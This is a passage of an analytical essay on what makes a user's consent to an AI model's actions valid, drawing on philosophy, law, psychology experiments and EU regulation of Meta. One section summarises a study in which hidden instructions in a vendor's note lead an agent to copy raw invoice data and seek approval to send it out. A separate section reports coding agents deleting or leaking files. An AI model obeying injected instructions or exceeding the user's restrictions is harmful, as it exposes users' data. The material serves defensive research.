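An assistant might also tell Dana something false. Suppose the prompt says that Northway will delete her file after the quote, but Northway will keep it. This fact is a deal-breaker, because Dana would have refused if she had known it. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) reviews the dispute over whether consent is valid when it is obtained by such a lie. Much of this literature is about sex.

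Dougherty holds that consent covers only the possibilities that the consenter means to allow, so it does not cover an encounter with a deal-breaking feature. On his view, each person decides which features matter, however unusual their preferences, because the purpose of consent is to let people govern their own lives. The bioethicists Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum reach the same result with the case of Riya, who tells Owen that she will not sleep with anyone in a relationship. Owen lies that he is single, and they have sex. Riya has waived her right against sex with a single Owen, so her waiver does not cover what took place.

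Others hold that some deceptions leave consent valid. Neil Manson argues that lies invalidate consent only when they concern extremely strong deal-breakers, such as a partner's identity, and not weak ones, such as a partner's occupation. Deborah Tuerkheimer is willing to say that a woman has validly consented to sex with a man she doesn't know is married, though Tuerkheimer thinks he has wronged the woman in another way.

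Jed Rubenfeld accepts that deception generally voids consent. He argues that if rape is sex without consent, then someone who lies about which university they attended in order to have sex commits rape. He finds this absurd, so he proposes to define rape as a violation of "self-possession", meaning physical control over one's own body. *No Way Around Consent* (2013) replies that this principle itself gives consent a crucial role, so it faces the same problem. Rubenfeld's example seems to show that the criminal law should not punish every lie that voids consent, but it doesn't show that such a lie leaves consent intact, because an act can wrong someone without being a crime.

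Courts have often used a different distinction, under which a lie about the act itself (fraud in the factum) voids consent, but a lie about some surrounding matter (fraud in the inducement) does not. Two New York cases show how unstable this distinction is. In 1888, a court held that a man had kidnapped a young woman by promising her work as a governess in Panama when he meant to put her in a brothel. Two years later, another court found no kidnapping when a man boarded a ship to Mexico for a railway job that he was told paid 35 dollars a month but really paid one Mexican dollar.

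Critics object that the result depends on how one describes the act. If Dana agreed to "sending my records to Northway", the lie about deletion concerns a surrounding matter, but if she agreed to "letting Northway look at my records for a quote", the lie concerns the act itself.

Dougherty's view seems better for an assistant. The usual worry is that it would turn ordinary people into serious wrongdoers over trivial or hidden preferences. But an assistant that discovers a prompt was false before it has sent anything can treat Dana's consent as void with little trouble, since it can correct the prompt and ask again.

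### How lay people judge deceived consent

Developers may prefer to settle such questions by collecting people's ratings of many cases and training a model to predict those ratings. Sommers ran five sets of experiments that suggest what such a model would learn. She recruited American adults online and gave them short stories. In most of the stories, one person has a stated deal-breaker, another knowingly lies about it, and the first then agrees.

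In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank falsely tells her he is single. 100 participants rated whether Ellen consented on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and only 12 per cent gave a rating below 50, although they scored Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Average consent ratings were also high in stories that did not involve sex, at 67 for a patient whose surgeon lied about insurance cover, 73 for people who bought a house after the seller lied about termites, and 82 for a man who let police in after they lied about what they were looking for. Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample and again found that most people thought the deceived person had consented.

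Perhaps these participants meant only that the person had said yes. To test this, Sommers gave 101 people a story about Sophia, who is about to have ankle surgery under anaesthesia. She wants her surgeon to correct a bunion on her other foot during the same operation, but only if her insurance pays. In one version, he truthfully tells her that it won't pay, she refuses, and he operates on the bunion anyway. In the other, he lies and she agrees. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved somewhat less punishment for operating against her wishes when he had lied (5.0 on a seven-point scale) than when she had refused (6.2).

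Sommers concludes that people treat a deceived yes as morally significant consent. The bunion case supports a weaker claim, that a deceived yes counted for something with these participants but for much less than full consent. A rating of 42 is below the midpoint, and when participants had to vote as jurors, 60 per cent of those who read about the lie still called the operation battery. For the refusal, 69 per cent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

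In an experiment with 111 people, the average consent rating was 76 when a man lied about being married, but 31 when he threatened to reveal a woman's embarrassing secret. Some other lies also led to low ratings. Among 152 other participants, ratings averaged 79 for a lie about marriage, 46 for a lie about HIV status, and 26 when a man impersonated his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend.

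Sommers's last experiment, with 604 people, tested whether a lie matters more when it concerns what the consenter cares about or what the act is. In one story, Brett volunteers to be examined in front of medical students because he wants to be useful. In one version, the professor lies about whether the students will learn anything. In the other, he says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears. Participants recognized that Brett cared more about the teaching, yet they saw less consent when the lie was about the body part. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023), a later chapter by Sommers, looks for a way to measure what is essential to an act without relying on ideas about consent. A linguistic test built on the word "by" predicted people's consent judgments, but one built on the phrase "basically doing" did not.

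A model trained on ratings like these would probably learn that a lie about which company receives Dana's file defeats her consent, but that a lie about how long the company keeps it does not, even if Dana cares only about how long. It would treat a fixed list of facts as essential, while both Dougherty and the Supreme Court allow for what matters to the particular person. Collecting more ratings would not correct this error, because it is systematic and would not average out.

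In most of Sommers's stories the liar knew the preference, so the ratings are not explained by a wish to protect recipients from losing a permission because of a preference they could not have known about. That protection might still be a defence of the lay view. Sommers does not treat the majority view as correct. Between an eighth and a half of participants rejected it, depending on the study, and a developer who trains on averages loses that disagreement.

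The developer's choice of question may matter as much as the choice of raters. The same participants rated Ellen's consent at 77 and the wrongness of Frank's conduct at 85, so "Did she consent?" and "Was it wrong to get her agreement this way?" would produce very different training data. All of these stories also involve an outright lie between people, so they don't show how participants would judge a software prompt that only omits something.

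### What people understand when they sign

Even an honest and complete disclosure can leave people uninformed. Clinical trials are a good place to measure this because researchers must explain a trial carefully and usually obtain a signature, and other researchers have often later asked participants what they understood.

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 such studies, covering 135 groups of participants or their parents. About 76 per cent understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 75 per cent that taking part was voluntary. Sixty-seven per cent understood the potential risks, but only 55 per cent could name one. Understanding was lowest for placebos (53 per cent) and randomization, the use of chance to assign treatments (52 per cent). Understanding had not improved over 30 years.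 A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also describes patients' comprehension as limited.

Some participants have a therapeutic misconception, which usually means that they mistake research for personal care. For example, a patient reads that a computer will assign the treatments at random, but still believes that the doctor will choose whichever is best for her. She could pass a test on the wording of the form without believing what it says. Nguyen and colleagues define the misconception more narrowly, as being unaware that the treatment may not succeed. Even by that definition, about 38 per cent of participants had it.

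These figures partly measure memory. Some of the studies questioned people immediately after they consented, but one interviewed 1,789 participants about five years after a cholesterol trial. Participants may therefore have understood more when they signed than the averages suggest. For the right to withdraw, though, later memory is the relevant measure, because participants cannot use a right they have forgotten.

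The pooled figures also show that a signature is weak evidence of valid consent. If valid consent to a randomized trial requires understanding randomization, about 48 per cent of the people who signed would not have given it, even if they met every other requirement. By the earlier result on minimum error, any rule based only on the signature would then be wrong in at least 48 per cent of cases, which is only slightly better than guessing at random.

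### Approving what an agent is about to do

A request to approve an AI agent's next action is also a disclosure, usually a very short one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains what they said not to send.

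Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect of the steps so far: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, so sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The facts come from a separate program that records the agent's actions, so the person does not have to rely on the agent's description. The person judges whether the action breaks the restriction.

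They tested the ledger against three other screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. The simplest showed only a short description of the action, and another added its exact details. A third also included the user's restriction and a full log in time order, which contained the same facts as the ledger. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all.

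| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organizing the same facts by consequence, as the ledger did, was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the estimated drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Because that interval includes zero, the ledger may not have reduced unsafe approvals compared with the log. The evidence that it made decisions faster is a little stronger.

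The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with or without it. Even with the ledger, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests overall, although they were taking part in a study and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone at work who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably be less careful.

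The ledger's accuracy also depends on the program behind it, which detected 107 of 120 violations in separate tests. In the study with volunteers, all the statements on the screen were correct, so nobody yet knows how often people would notice a wrong one. A clear, confidently worded summary might make them less likely to check.

In ordinary use, people often don't read the prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to this. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions go ahead automatically, for example by switching on "YOLO mode", and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; six reports involved both. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever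 code is in that file.

These counts can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because people rarely file a report when nothing has gone wrong. But the reports do illustrate two ways a person can be uninformed. A person may read an opaque command without being told its effects, or may use YOLO mode and be told nothing about the particular action, although a log could still mark that action as approved.

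Zhong and colleagues connect uninformative prompts to what security researchers call approval fatigue. Users face hundreds of prompts in a session, many of them uninformative, and give up reading them. More informative prompts alone may not fix this, because they take longer to read. At the median times in the ledger study, 200 conventional prompts would take about 54 minutes and 200 ledger screens about 110 minutes.

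Asking less often would help more. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them. The user makes one decision about what the agent changed, instead of many about commands whose effects they would have to predict. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This works for changes the user can still discard. Reading a secret or sending a file cannot be undone, so the filesystem can ask the user first. Dana's assistant would also have to ask first, because it cannot recall her health records once Northway has them.

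## Whether the person was competent and free from pressure

Suppose Dana has read in the prompt that Northway keeps files for ten years. Her consent can still be invalid if she cannot use this information to decide, or if someone has made it too hard for her to refuse.

### Four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out the standard account of capacity in 1988. A person with capacity can understand the relevant facts, appreciate that they apply to her, reason about the options and express a choice. Grisso and Appelbaum later helped develop the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview that tests these abilities. In about 20 minutes, the interviewer explains the patient's own condition and the proposed treatment, asks questions and scores the answers.

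| Ability | What the interviewer asks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The condition, the treatment and its risks and benefits, in the patient's own words | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | Whether the patient doubts having the condition, whether the treatment might help, and why | 0–4 |
| Reasoning | How the options compare, how each would affect daily life, and whether the choice fits the reasons given | 0–8 |
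| Expressing a choice | Which option the patient wants | 0–2 |

The reasoning score depends on how the patient reaches a choice, not on whether the choice is wise. If Dana were sedated, she might repeat "ten years" correctly and earn points for understanding, but forget it before she could compare it with the benefit of a quote.

The scores have no pass mark, so the interviewer has to judge whether they are good enough for the decision at hand. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the standard should rise with the risk of the choice. Critics object that a patient could then be competent to accept a safe and effective treatment but not to refuse it, even though both choices require understanding the same facts. One way to avoid this is to require more evidence of capacity when the stakes are higher, rather than more capacity. An assistant would then check more carefully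 before it sends Dana's health records than before it orders her lunch.

### One decision at one time

Two court cases about gangrene illustrate why capacity is judged for a particular decision and not for a person as a whole. In an English case reported in 1994, a man known as C, who had paranoid schizophrenia and lived in a secure hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his leg below the knee. He falsely believed that he had had a distinguished career in medicine. His surgeon put his chance of surviving without the amputation at about 15 per cent. The judge found that C had understood, believed and weighed what the doctors told him about his foot, and so had the capacity to refuse. C survived and kept his foot.

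Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman in Tennessee, also refused amputation. In 1978, a court found her lucid and intelligent on other subjects, but she insisted that her feet were black from soot and dirt. She could not appreciate that she had gangrene, so the court held that she lacked capacity for this decision. If an assistant had stored a single competence entry for each person, it would probably have marked C as incompetent and Northern as competent, and both entries would have been wrong about the amputation.

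A diagnosis is also a poor guide to competence. In research Grisso and Appelbaum published in 1995, nearly half of the patients hospitalized with schizophrenia performed adequately on every measure of decision-making.

Capacity can change within hours, as delirium comes and goes or sedation wears off. Dana needs it when she taps yes, but not necessarily when the records go out, just as a surgical patient's consent remains valid while the patient is unconscious. The rule that requires *yes* and ¬*sedated* at the same step therefore checks for sedation at the right time, although sedation is only one of many causes of incapacity.

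### What a clear yes is worth

Dana's tap demonstrates only the last of the four abilities. It is weak evidence of the other three, because there is little reason to expect people with capacity to say yes much more often than people without it. Suppose that 260 of 1,000 hospital patients lack capacity, and that 90 per cent of each group agree to what their doctor recommends. Then 900 patients say yes, and 234 of them lack capacity, which is 26 per cent, the same share as among all 1,000 patients.

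*Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums and Zembrzuska, 2011) reviewed 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness. It estimated that about 26 per cent of medical inpatients lacked capacity for treatment decisions (95 per cent interval, 18 to 35 per cent), compared with 2.8 per cent of healthy elderly people. The reference standard was an evaluation by a forensic or psychiatric expert, according to NEJM Clinician.

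The patients' own clinicians recognized only 42 per cent of those who lacked capacity (interval 30 to 53 per cent). When they did judge that a patient lacked capacity, they were usually right. Sessums and Zembrzuska express this as a likelihood ratio of 7.9, meaning that clinicians were 7.9 times as likely to reach that judgment about a patient without capacity as about a patient with it. For comparison, they give ratios for the Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE), which they consider the best available instrument. Applied to 1,000 inpatients, of whom 260 lack capacity, these estimates imply roughly the following:

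| Method | Incapacity found | Incapacity missed | Competent patients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' usual judgment | 109 | 151 | 39 |
| ACE | 211 | 49 | 71 |

With clinicians' usual judgment, 852 patients would have no warning in their notes, and about 18 per cent of them would lack capacity. With the ACE, about 7 per cent of the patients without a warning would lack capacity. These figures are approximate because the intervals around the likelihood ratios are wide. Better detection may also harm competent patients who are wrongly flagged, because they could lose the right to decide for themselves.

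General tests of cognition are less useful. A score below 20 on the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination makes incapacity considerably more likely, and a score above 24 makes it less likely, but a score from 20 to 24 hardly changes the odds.

Clinicians miss so many cases of incapacity partly because they seldom look for them. According to *Decisions, decisions* (Today's Hospitalist, 2019), doctors usually become concerned only when they see something as obvious as delirium or severe dementia, but pleasant, cooperative patients can lack capacity too. When a patient agrees, nothing prompts the doctor to ask more questions. Bower's *Medical Decisions in Question* describes similar results from a London hospital, where about a third of a mostly elderly group could not understand the treatment decisions they faced, but their doctors rated only a few as incapacitated.

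Most people who use an assistant are not in hospital, so a much smaller share of them will lack capacity. But the assistant has less evidence to judge by than a doctor who sees the patient in person. If it relies on Dana sounding normal and cooperating, it will probably miss the same kinds of people that doctors miss.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Dana may have full capacity and still tap yes only because someone has pressured her. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing their outcomes with a baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave Dana worse off than the baseline. It is an offer if agreeing would leave her better off than the baseline and refusing would leave her no worse off. "Agree or I'll fire you" is normally a threat, and "agree and I'll give you a voucher" is normally an offer.

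It is difficult to choose *b*, which could be a factual baseline (what would have happened without the proposal) or a moral one (what the person is entitled to). Suppose Dana's employer has owed her 1,000 dollars in overtime for a year and did not intend to pay. Now he offers to pay, but only if she lets Northway see her health records.

On the factual baseline, *b* is zero. Refusing leaves Dana where she would have been anyway, so the employer has made her an offer. On the moral baseline, *b* is 1,000 dollars because the money is already hers. Refusing leaves her 1,000 dollars below that baseline, so he has threatened her.

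Nozick's own case was a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. Nozick thought that when the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, the baseline is normally whichever the person would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), used a moral baseline throughout and added a second condition, that the person must have no acceptable alternative to giving in. A wrongful threat to send Dana a rude email would probably not invalidate her consent, since she could put up with the email.

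Under Wertheimer's moral baseline, Dana's employer threatens nobody if he has paid everyone a Christmas bonus for years without owing it, and this year pays it only to staff who share their records. This is awkward because Dana could feel the loss as much as a pay cut. Critics also object that we must settle what people owe each other before we can identify coercion, so coercion cannot help us settle what they owe.

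The moral baseline still seems the better choice for consent. On the factual baseline, the employer could turn a threat into an offer by mistreating Dana for long enough. An assistant that learned its baseline from past data would make this mistake. After a year of payroll records without overtime, it would expect no overtime and classify the proposal as generous.

### Threats from a third party

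Dana's employer makes the threat, but Northway receives the file. Philosophers disagree about whether a threat from someone other than the recipient invalidates consent. If coercion invalidates consent because it takes away Dana's control over her own boundaries, it should not matter who makes the threat. If the reason is instead that people should not profit from their own wrongdoing, an insurer that knew nothing of the threat could perhaps rely on her consent.

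Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, someone who agrees because of a third party's threat can normally cancel the contract. They can't cancel if the other side had no reason to know of the threat and has, in good faith, given something of value or materially relied on the deal. This rule sensibly allocates losses between two parties who have both behaved well, but it doesn't show that Dana's consent was valid, since Northway could wrong her without being to blame.

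Joseph Millum argues that a serious and illegitimate third-party threat invalidates consent, but that the recipient may sometimes be justified in going ahead anyway. If the employer will fire Dana unless her file reaches Northway, she may well prefer, given the threat, that the assistant send it. The rule G(send → valid_consent) would forbid sending it and leave her worse off, although its purpose was to protect her.

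### Need and unequal power

A person can have no acceptable alternative even though nobody has threatened her. Someone with a ruptured appendix must have surgery or risk death, and hardly anyone thinks this invalidates her consent. If it did, surgeons could not get valid consent from the patients who most need surgery.

The harder cases involve a recipient who takes advantage of someone's need. Joel Feinberg imagined a rich man who offers to pay for a child's lifesaving operation if the child's mother becomes his mistress. Feinberg called this a coercive offer because it gives the mother a new option while controlling her choice. On Wertheimer's account, the man may well exploit her but does not coerce her, since he proposes to withhold only what he does not owe. A practical argument for Wertheimer's view is that if desperate people could not validly accept such terms, they would lose an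 option they may judge to be their best. But a person who would have to accept almost any terms has little of the control that consent is meant to provide. Singh asks whether consent is right if it comes from someone desperate, and leaves the question open.

A powerful person can make a request without threatening anyone or exploiting any need, so Singh lists unequal power separately from coercion, as the requirement that the recipient not subjugate the consenter. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, cite the legal scholar Marcy Strauss, who argues that many people will always feel coerced when a police officer asks to search them. They also cite judges and scholars who describe Black men as complying with the police out of fear for their safety.

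It seems more plausible that inequality is evidence of pressure than that it invalidates consent by itself. Inequality makes an unspoken penalty more likely and harder to resist, but if it alone invalidated consent, no employee could validly agree to anything an employer asked, even a move to a better office. Treating inequality as evidence means that someone has to estimate how much pressure a particular person was under.

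It is hard to tell from consent rates whether people agreed freely. In Illinois in 2017, 85 per cent of white drivers, 87 per cent of African American drivers and 90 per cent of Hispanic drivers consented when police asked to search their cars. If fear motivated some of these drivers more than others, the rates barely reflect it.

### A request for an unlocked phone

Sommers and Bohns recruited 203 undergraduates at an American university to test how well outsiders judge such pressure. When some participants arrived for what seemed to be an ordinary study, a student experimenter in everyday clothes asked them to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take the phones out of the room and "check for some things". Other participants only read a description of this request and predicted the response. Half of all participants kept passwords or similar sensitive information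 on their phones.

Of the 103 people who received the real request, 100 handed over their phones, 56 of them without hesitation. Among the observers, 28 per cent thought they would comply themselves, and only 14 per cent thought a reasonable person would, which was 83 percentage points below the actual rate.

The result does not seem to be limited to the laboratory. Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search during six months of 2006, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns offered people online a dollar for guessing this rate almost exactly, the average guess was 65 per cent. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) reports later experiments in which researchers asked to read the search history on people's phones. Twenty-seven per cent of observers predicted that they would agree, and 92 per cent of those asked did. The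 gap also appeared with requests to search bags and in a more representative sample.

High compliance alone doesn't prove that people felt unable to refuse. The students may have trusted a university laboratory, and some may not have minded. The 2019 experiment also measured how free people felt, using a seven-point scale that combined ratings such as "easy", "awkward" and "pressured". Those who received the request averaged 3.3, while observers expected a reasonable person to score 4.1. This difference is real, but much smaller than the difference between what observers predicted people would do and what they did.

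American courts ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse a search, and judges often infer that they would have if the officer was polite and made no threat. The experiments suggest that such judgments are biased towards finding consent voluntary. An agent trained on outsiders' ratings of whether people could have said no would have the same bias.

The bias also makes a common safeguard, telling people that they can refuse, look stronger than it is. In a second experiment, Sommers and Bohns told some participants that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. Of the participants who were told this, 81 per cent knew that they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Yet 83 per cent of the notified participants still handed over an unlocked phone, compared with 90 per cent of the others, and they did not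 report feeling significantly freer.

Only 105 people received the request, so the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The results are compatible with anything from a rise in compliance of about 6 percentage points to a drop of about 20. The study does show that people can know they are free to refuse and comply anyway. Sommers and Bohns suggest that refusing feels like accusing the other person of being untrustworthy, and that most people will give up a good deal to avoid that embarrassment.

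None of the 100 phone searches counts as coerced under a definition based on threats, such as Nozick's or Wertheimer's, because the experimenter proposed no penalty. There was no benefit to bargain over either. *Criminal Procedure Without Consent* points out that a defendant who accepts a plea bargain gets a benefit such as a lower sentence, while someone who agrees to a police search gets no legal benefit. Whether such consent is valid depends on how much social discomfort a person should be able to withstand, which the accounts of threats and offers do not address.

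Dana's assistant may exert less pressure than the student did. In earlier work by Bohns and others, fewer people complied with requests made by email or flyer than with requests made in person. But software can recreate some of the social setting. Berzuk and colleagues cite a robot that persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets". An agent that also chooses whom to ask, when, and how insistently could apply more pressure than any single prompt does.

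### Consent or pay

Meta and European regulators have long disputed whether users choose freely on a screen. In November 2023, Meta let Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union either pay a monthly subscription to see no ads, or use the service without paying and let Meta use their personal data to target ads at them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that consent be freely given. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the few very large platforms it regulates to offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to users who refuse to have their data combined.

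Whether Meta's terms were a threat or an offer depends on what it owed a user who said no. If Meta owed nobody a free social network, it was offering a discount in exchange for data. If users were entitled to an equivalent service without giving up their data, the fee was a penalty for refusing. Philosophers could dispute what Meta owed, but the DMA partly settles the question in law by entitling users to that equivalent service.

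The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted an opinion on such models on 17 April 2024. According to Folks in *Pay, OK or a third way*, the board found that large platforms' practices fell short of the GDPR's principles. PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog* lists the board's main concerns. Fees should not be high enough to coerce users into agreeing, and users who refuse should not suffer harm such as exclusion from a service. Companies should consider their power over users and let them accept some uses of their data and reject others.

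The board advised platforms that charge for the alternative to seriously consider adding another free version, without advertising based on people's behaviour, though it did not forbid fees. It distinguishes penalties, need and power, much as the philosophers do, but weighs them together, so it doesn't have to decide which of them would invalidate consent on its own.

A year later, on 23 April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA because, in the words of Euronews (2026), the model "did not give users a genuine choice" over how Meta used their data. The decision covers only the two-option version from March 2024, when the DMA's obligations took effect, to November 2024 (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*). By then, Meta had added a free version with less personalised ads, which the Commission was still assessing.

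BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by the European Consumer Organisation, describes how that version worked. Users first chose between paying and seeing ads. Those who chose ads saw a message that they were "all set" before they were offered a choice between more and less personalised ads. BEUC thinks it highly likely that the great majority never reached that second choice. It infers this from the design of the screens and gives no usage figures, but the inference is reasonable.

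In December 2025, the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that Meta would give users a new choice in January 2026 between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission called this the first such choice on Meta's networks. Meta had offered an option for less personalised ads since November 2024, so the Commission apparently did not regard an option behind the "all set" screen as an effective choice.

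BEUC, a consumer group, tested the January version and thinks it still breaks the law. Meta has removed the "all set" screen, but users still have to choose between paying and seeing ads before they learn about the less personalised option. That option interrupts their browsing with ad breaks, which are hard to reconcile with draft guidelines that the Commission and the data protection board published in October 2025. Under those guidelines, the alternative should not differ in performance or experience. Meta might answer that it needs to show less targeted ads differently because they earn less.

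Meta also carries over each user's earlier setting as the new default, so someone who never reached the second choice in 2024 would probably find personalised ads already selected in 2026. If they leave the setting alone, Meta will record them as consenting, even though they may not have paid attention to the setting for two years.

The legal question still appears to be open in late 2026. The 2025 decision does not cover the January version, and BEUC has asked the Commission to impose periodic penalty payments. The Commission said it would collect evidence on how many users choose each option. As with the phones, a high number choosing full personalisation would be ambiguous, because users might like personalised ads or might have followed the easiest path. A more informative test would show some users all the options on one screen and others the current sequence. If many more people accepted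 full personalisation in the sequence, the difference would measure how much of the agreement came from the layout.

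## What the consent covers and how long it lasts

Consent that is informed, competent and unpressured still covers only certain acts, and only for a time. Dana's tap allows the assistant to send her health records to Northway for a quote, but not to post them online. Once she withdraws her consent, it permits nothing further.

### Intention or evidence

Suppose the prompt reads, "Send your health summary to Northway?" Dana remembers a one-page sheet listing her blood group and vaccinations, assumes that is the health summary, and taps yes. But on every screen, including this one, the app uses "health summary" to mean her full 40-page record, and the assistant sends all 40 pages.

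If the consenter's intention fixes the scope of consent, Dana consented to one page, and sending the other 39 wronged her, although the developer may not be to blame. This view is natural if consent is an attitude, as Alexander, Hurd and Westen hold in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. The argument from autonomy also supports the view, since Dana's boundaries should move exactly as far as she chose to move them.

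Dougherty (2021) disagrees in *The Scope of Consent*. He argues that consent is behaviour that expresses the consenter's will about how someone else acts, and that its scope depends on evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. The app's consistent usage is evidence that "health summary" meant the full record, so on his view Dana's consent probably covered all 40 pages. She made a mistake, but the assistant didn't wrong her. In his earlier argument about deal-breakers, Dougherty had held that the consenter's intentions determine the scope of consent.

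The evidential view does not always favour whoever wrote the prompt. If Dana had typed "just the page with my vaccinations, right?" a minute earlier, that message would be evidence that the consent covered only that page, and the two views would agree.

The intention view has trouble explaining why Dana's consent covers every step of sending a file. The file is copied into memory and passes through a network operator's machines, and she had no intentions about either. *The Scope of Consent*, a reference entry with the same title as Dougherty's book, makes the general point that what consent permits is not the same as the content of the act of consent. A defender of the intention view can reply that Dana meant to allow whatever sending a file normally involves. But then the scope of her consent depends partly on what is normal, not only on what she intended.

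Anyone who holds the evidential view has to specify which evidence counts. An assistant that can search years of Dana's messages might find one saying she hates sharing her medical history. Her tap could then permit the assistant to do less than it would permit a clerk who has seen only the form. That seems acceptable, since a recipient with better evidence of what she meant has less excuse for getting it wrong.

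A more serious worry is that the developer produces most of the evidence. A company can widen what a tap permits by defining "health summary" broadly on every screen. The intention view avoids this, because no wording can make Dana consent to something she did not mean to allow. To be safe on both views, a developer can have the assistant show Dana the 40 pages before it asks, or send only the part that both views cover.

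### What the records are for

The scope of consent includes purposes, and an agent's purpose is harder to observe than the file it sends. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) defines an action as being for a purpose if the agent chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

They give the example of a hospital physician who also owns a private practice, which tests for bone damage with a new way of reading X-rays. He takes a patient's X-ray and forwards the medical record to his own practice. American health privacy law allows this if it is for treatment, but he also has a financial motive. The log would contain the same two events either way:

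⟨{xray}, {forward}⟩.

To find out whether the forwarding could have been for treatment, an auditor builds a model of the physician's choices, called a Markov decision process. It lists the states the patient and the record can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward *r* measures how well each action serves the purpose in each state. The value of following a plan σ from state *q* is

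V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ Pr(q′ | q, σ(q)) · V(σ, q′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *q′*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal plan has the highest value. If the physician cared only about treatment, everything he did would belong to an optimal plan for treatment. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude redundant actions, which the physician could have left out without any loss to the purpose.

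The auditor can now rule some explanations out.

| What the auditor finds | Could the forwarding have been for treatment? |
|---|---|
| He forwarded the record before taking the X-ray | No, because the practice can only work on X-rays |
| The X-ray already made the diagnosis obvious | No, because the forwarding was redundant |
| Another specialist would have given a better diagnosis | No, because a better plan was available |
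| No other option was better for the patient | Yes, but it could also have been for profit |

Forwarding the record can be for treatment even if it wasn't necessary. If two specialists were equally good, the physician could have used either, but he needed one of them, so sending the record to the one he chose was still for treatment. The forwarding also doesn't have to succeed, just as a test's purpose is still diagnosis when it fails to produce one.

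In the last row, the same log fits an optimal plan for treatment and an optimal plan for profit. The audit can therefore prove a violation but not compliance. Even the proof of a violation assumes that the physician plans perfectly. A physician who forwarded the record for treatment, wrongly thinking his own practice was the best choice, would fail the audit. People also often have several purposes at once, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to say which purpose an action serves.

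Dana's case is similar. If Northway receives her file and offers her a policy a week later, the offer could be the quote she wanted or the start of a marketing campaign. Evidence from outside the log could help tell which, for example by showing whether Northway also used the file to choose other products to advertise to her.

### Consent along a chain of agents

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that one instruction can start a long chain of actions, and that each further step makes it harder to trace who is responsible. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) models what happens to the original consent along such a chain, using robots as the example.

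A hospital patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The nurse delegates the delivery of medication to a pharmacy robot, which delegates giving it to a bedside robot. Haklidir represents the consent as a tuple, an ordered list of six parts:

C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩.

- H is the person who consents.
- A is the set of actions they authorize.
- S is the space in which the actions may take place, such as a room or a region of the body.
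- T is the period, with a start and an end.
- E is a list of exclusions.
- P is 1 if the recipient may delegate the consent and 0 if not. It is 0 unless someone sets it to 1.

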